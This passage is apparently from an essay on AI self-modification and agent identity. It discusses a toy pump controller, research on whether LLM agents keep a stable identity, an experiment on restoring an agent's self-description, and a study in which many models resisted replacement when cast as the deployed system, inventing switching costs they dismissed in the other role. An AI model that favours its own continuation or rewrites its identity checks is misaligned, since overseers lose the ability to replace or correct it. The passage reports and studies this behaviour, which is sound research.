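Suppose the state is (e, r), where *e* describes the evaluator and *r* the records, and Π sets the records to zero, so that Π(e, r) = (e, 0). If a change U doubles the records, so that U(e, r) = (e, 2r), applying Π and U in either order gives (e, 0). If U instead adds the records to the evaluator, so that U(e, r) = (e + r, r), applying Π first gives (e, 0) but applying U first gives (e + r, 0), so this change doesn't preserve the criterion.

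Perrier calls self-modification *weak* when some criterion of this kind stays in place and *strong* when the system also changes the distinctions it uses to represent itself. In the strong case, Perrier argues, a system has an identity only relative to whatever structure someone chooses to treat as fixed. Existing systems don't modify themselves in the strong sense. Promptbreeder, for example, rewrites the prompts that generate and evaluate its later prompts, but other parts of it don't change.

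The equation is a weak test of sameness. The change U(e, r) = (−e, r) passes it, even though a controller with its evaluator's sign reversed might rank a dry town first. Perrier also quickly infers that a system that *can* change every part of itself has no stable identity. A controller might be able to replace its identity test but never do so, and the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe would often have a reason to keep the test.

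The exclusion argument is vulnerable if the controller can revise the test itself. A controller that applied the evaluator criterion could first replace it with the physical one, and Rewrite would then count as survival because the processor stays in place. McFadzean's trusted core is meant to prevent this. It fits Perrier's claim that something must stay outside the modification, but an engineer still has to choose which test goes into the core.

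### Language models and their selves

AI systems built on language models make these cases ordinary. A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, and developers turn it into an agent by calling it repeatedly and giving it tools and stored notes. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, ask whether the result meets four conditions that we normally expect of an agent:

- *Identifiability:* We can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
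- *Continuity:* It remains the same agent during a session.
- *Persistence:* It remains the same agent from one session to another.
- *Consistency:* Its descriptions and actions do not contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett argue that the underlying model undermines all four properties. It keeps no record of one call when it answers the next, and it chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A small change in wording can greatly alter its behaviour. The model receives everything as text, including the description of who it is supposed to be, which makes it hard to separate the agent from the user's prompt. One model can serve many agents at once, and an observer may be unable to tell whether two requests went to the same one. They recommend measuring these properties before, during and after deployment.

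Their case is stronger against a bare model than against a complete agent. A stored memory gives the whole system a lasting state even if the model has none, much as the pump controller might keep its records on a separate disk. They point out that whoever selects or shortens the stored text then controls how much continuity there is, which makes the continuity fragile but doesn't eliminate it.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds asked in *Role play with large language models* (2023) what a chatbot would try to preserve if it played a character that wants to survive. It might protect the stored model, the current conversation or the character, because a program that runs on many machines has no end point as clear as the death of a human body.

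An engineer might try to settle which future counts as the same agent by giving the agent a written description of itself. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring such a description also restores behaviour. The original description instructed an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, while an edited version instructed it to be brief and decisive. Under the edited version, the agent built up memories of users who wanted fast, confident answers. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. The agent completed five tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security patch when information was incomplete, and a second model scored its answers.

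| Condition | Decisiveness score | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The agent again described itself as the original agent, but about two-thirds of the shift in its behaviour remained, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

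Tallam acknowledges that one model family and five tasks provide limited evidence. The stored memories also recorded what users had asked for, so the agent may just have been following their wishes. A second pilot measured how far 240 responses from two model families were in meaning from the original agent's. With the original description restored, the average distance was about 0.8 times what it had been with the edited description and the memories. But these memories were 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, and the pilot had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memories. Tallam therefore can't tell whether the agent retained its edited character or whether any extra text would have changed its answers. Either way, an agent can't rely on reading its own description to check whether it is still the same.

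### The role-swap test

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested whether models favour whichever system they are told they are. In its 1,000 generated scenarios, a newer system scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average than the one in use. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice with the scores unchanged, once as the deployed system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it.

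A model shows the bias in a scenario if it recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, and installing the new one when it plays the new one. The share of scenarios in which models showed the bias ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40 per cent. A model choosing at random would show the bias in 25 per cent of scenarios, but it would recommend against its own system in both roles just as often, which Migliarini and colleagues report was extremely rare.

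The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 points better. When playing the old system, models invented switching costs and operational risks that they dismissed when playing the new one. Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge without a role. These judgments generally agreed more with those made as the new system than with those made as the old one, which suggests that resistance to replacement caused most of the reversals. The pattern was less clear for small improvements. In those cases, gpt-oss-20b's judgments without a role mostly agreed with those it made as the old system, so some of its reversals there probably came from self-promotion when it played the new one.

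The rate also depended on how the prompt described the relation between the two systems. Calling the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent in one version of Qwen3-30B and from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent in its reasoning version. The models seem to have resisted less when the successor sounded like a continuation of themselves. The second drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because that model's baseline rate had a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs.

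These results are evidence about how models behave when a prompt assigns them a role. They don't show that a rational agent must protect itself, since Migliarini and colleagues count the reversals as failures of rationality. The researchers also warn that the rate measures choices under constraint and can't reveal motives. The same model plays both systems, so it is defending a role the prompt gave it and may just be arguing for its side.

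The reversals also don't have to involve a contradiction. An agent that wanted above all to be the one running would keep the old system when it was the old system and install the new one when it was the new one. It would want the same thing both times. Its answers are a mistake only because the task was to choose the better software.

A low rate doesn't prove good reasoning either. In a version of the test with real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in 51 to 100 per cent of trials against nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. A model that always agrees to be replaced is consistent across the two roles, but it can still hand the pumps to a worse controller.
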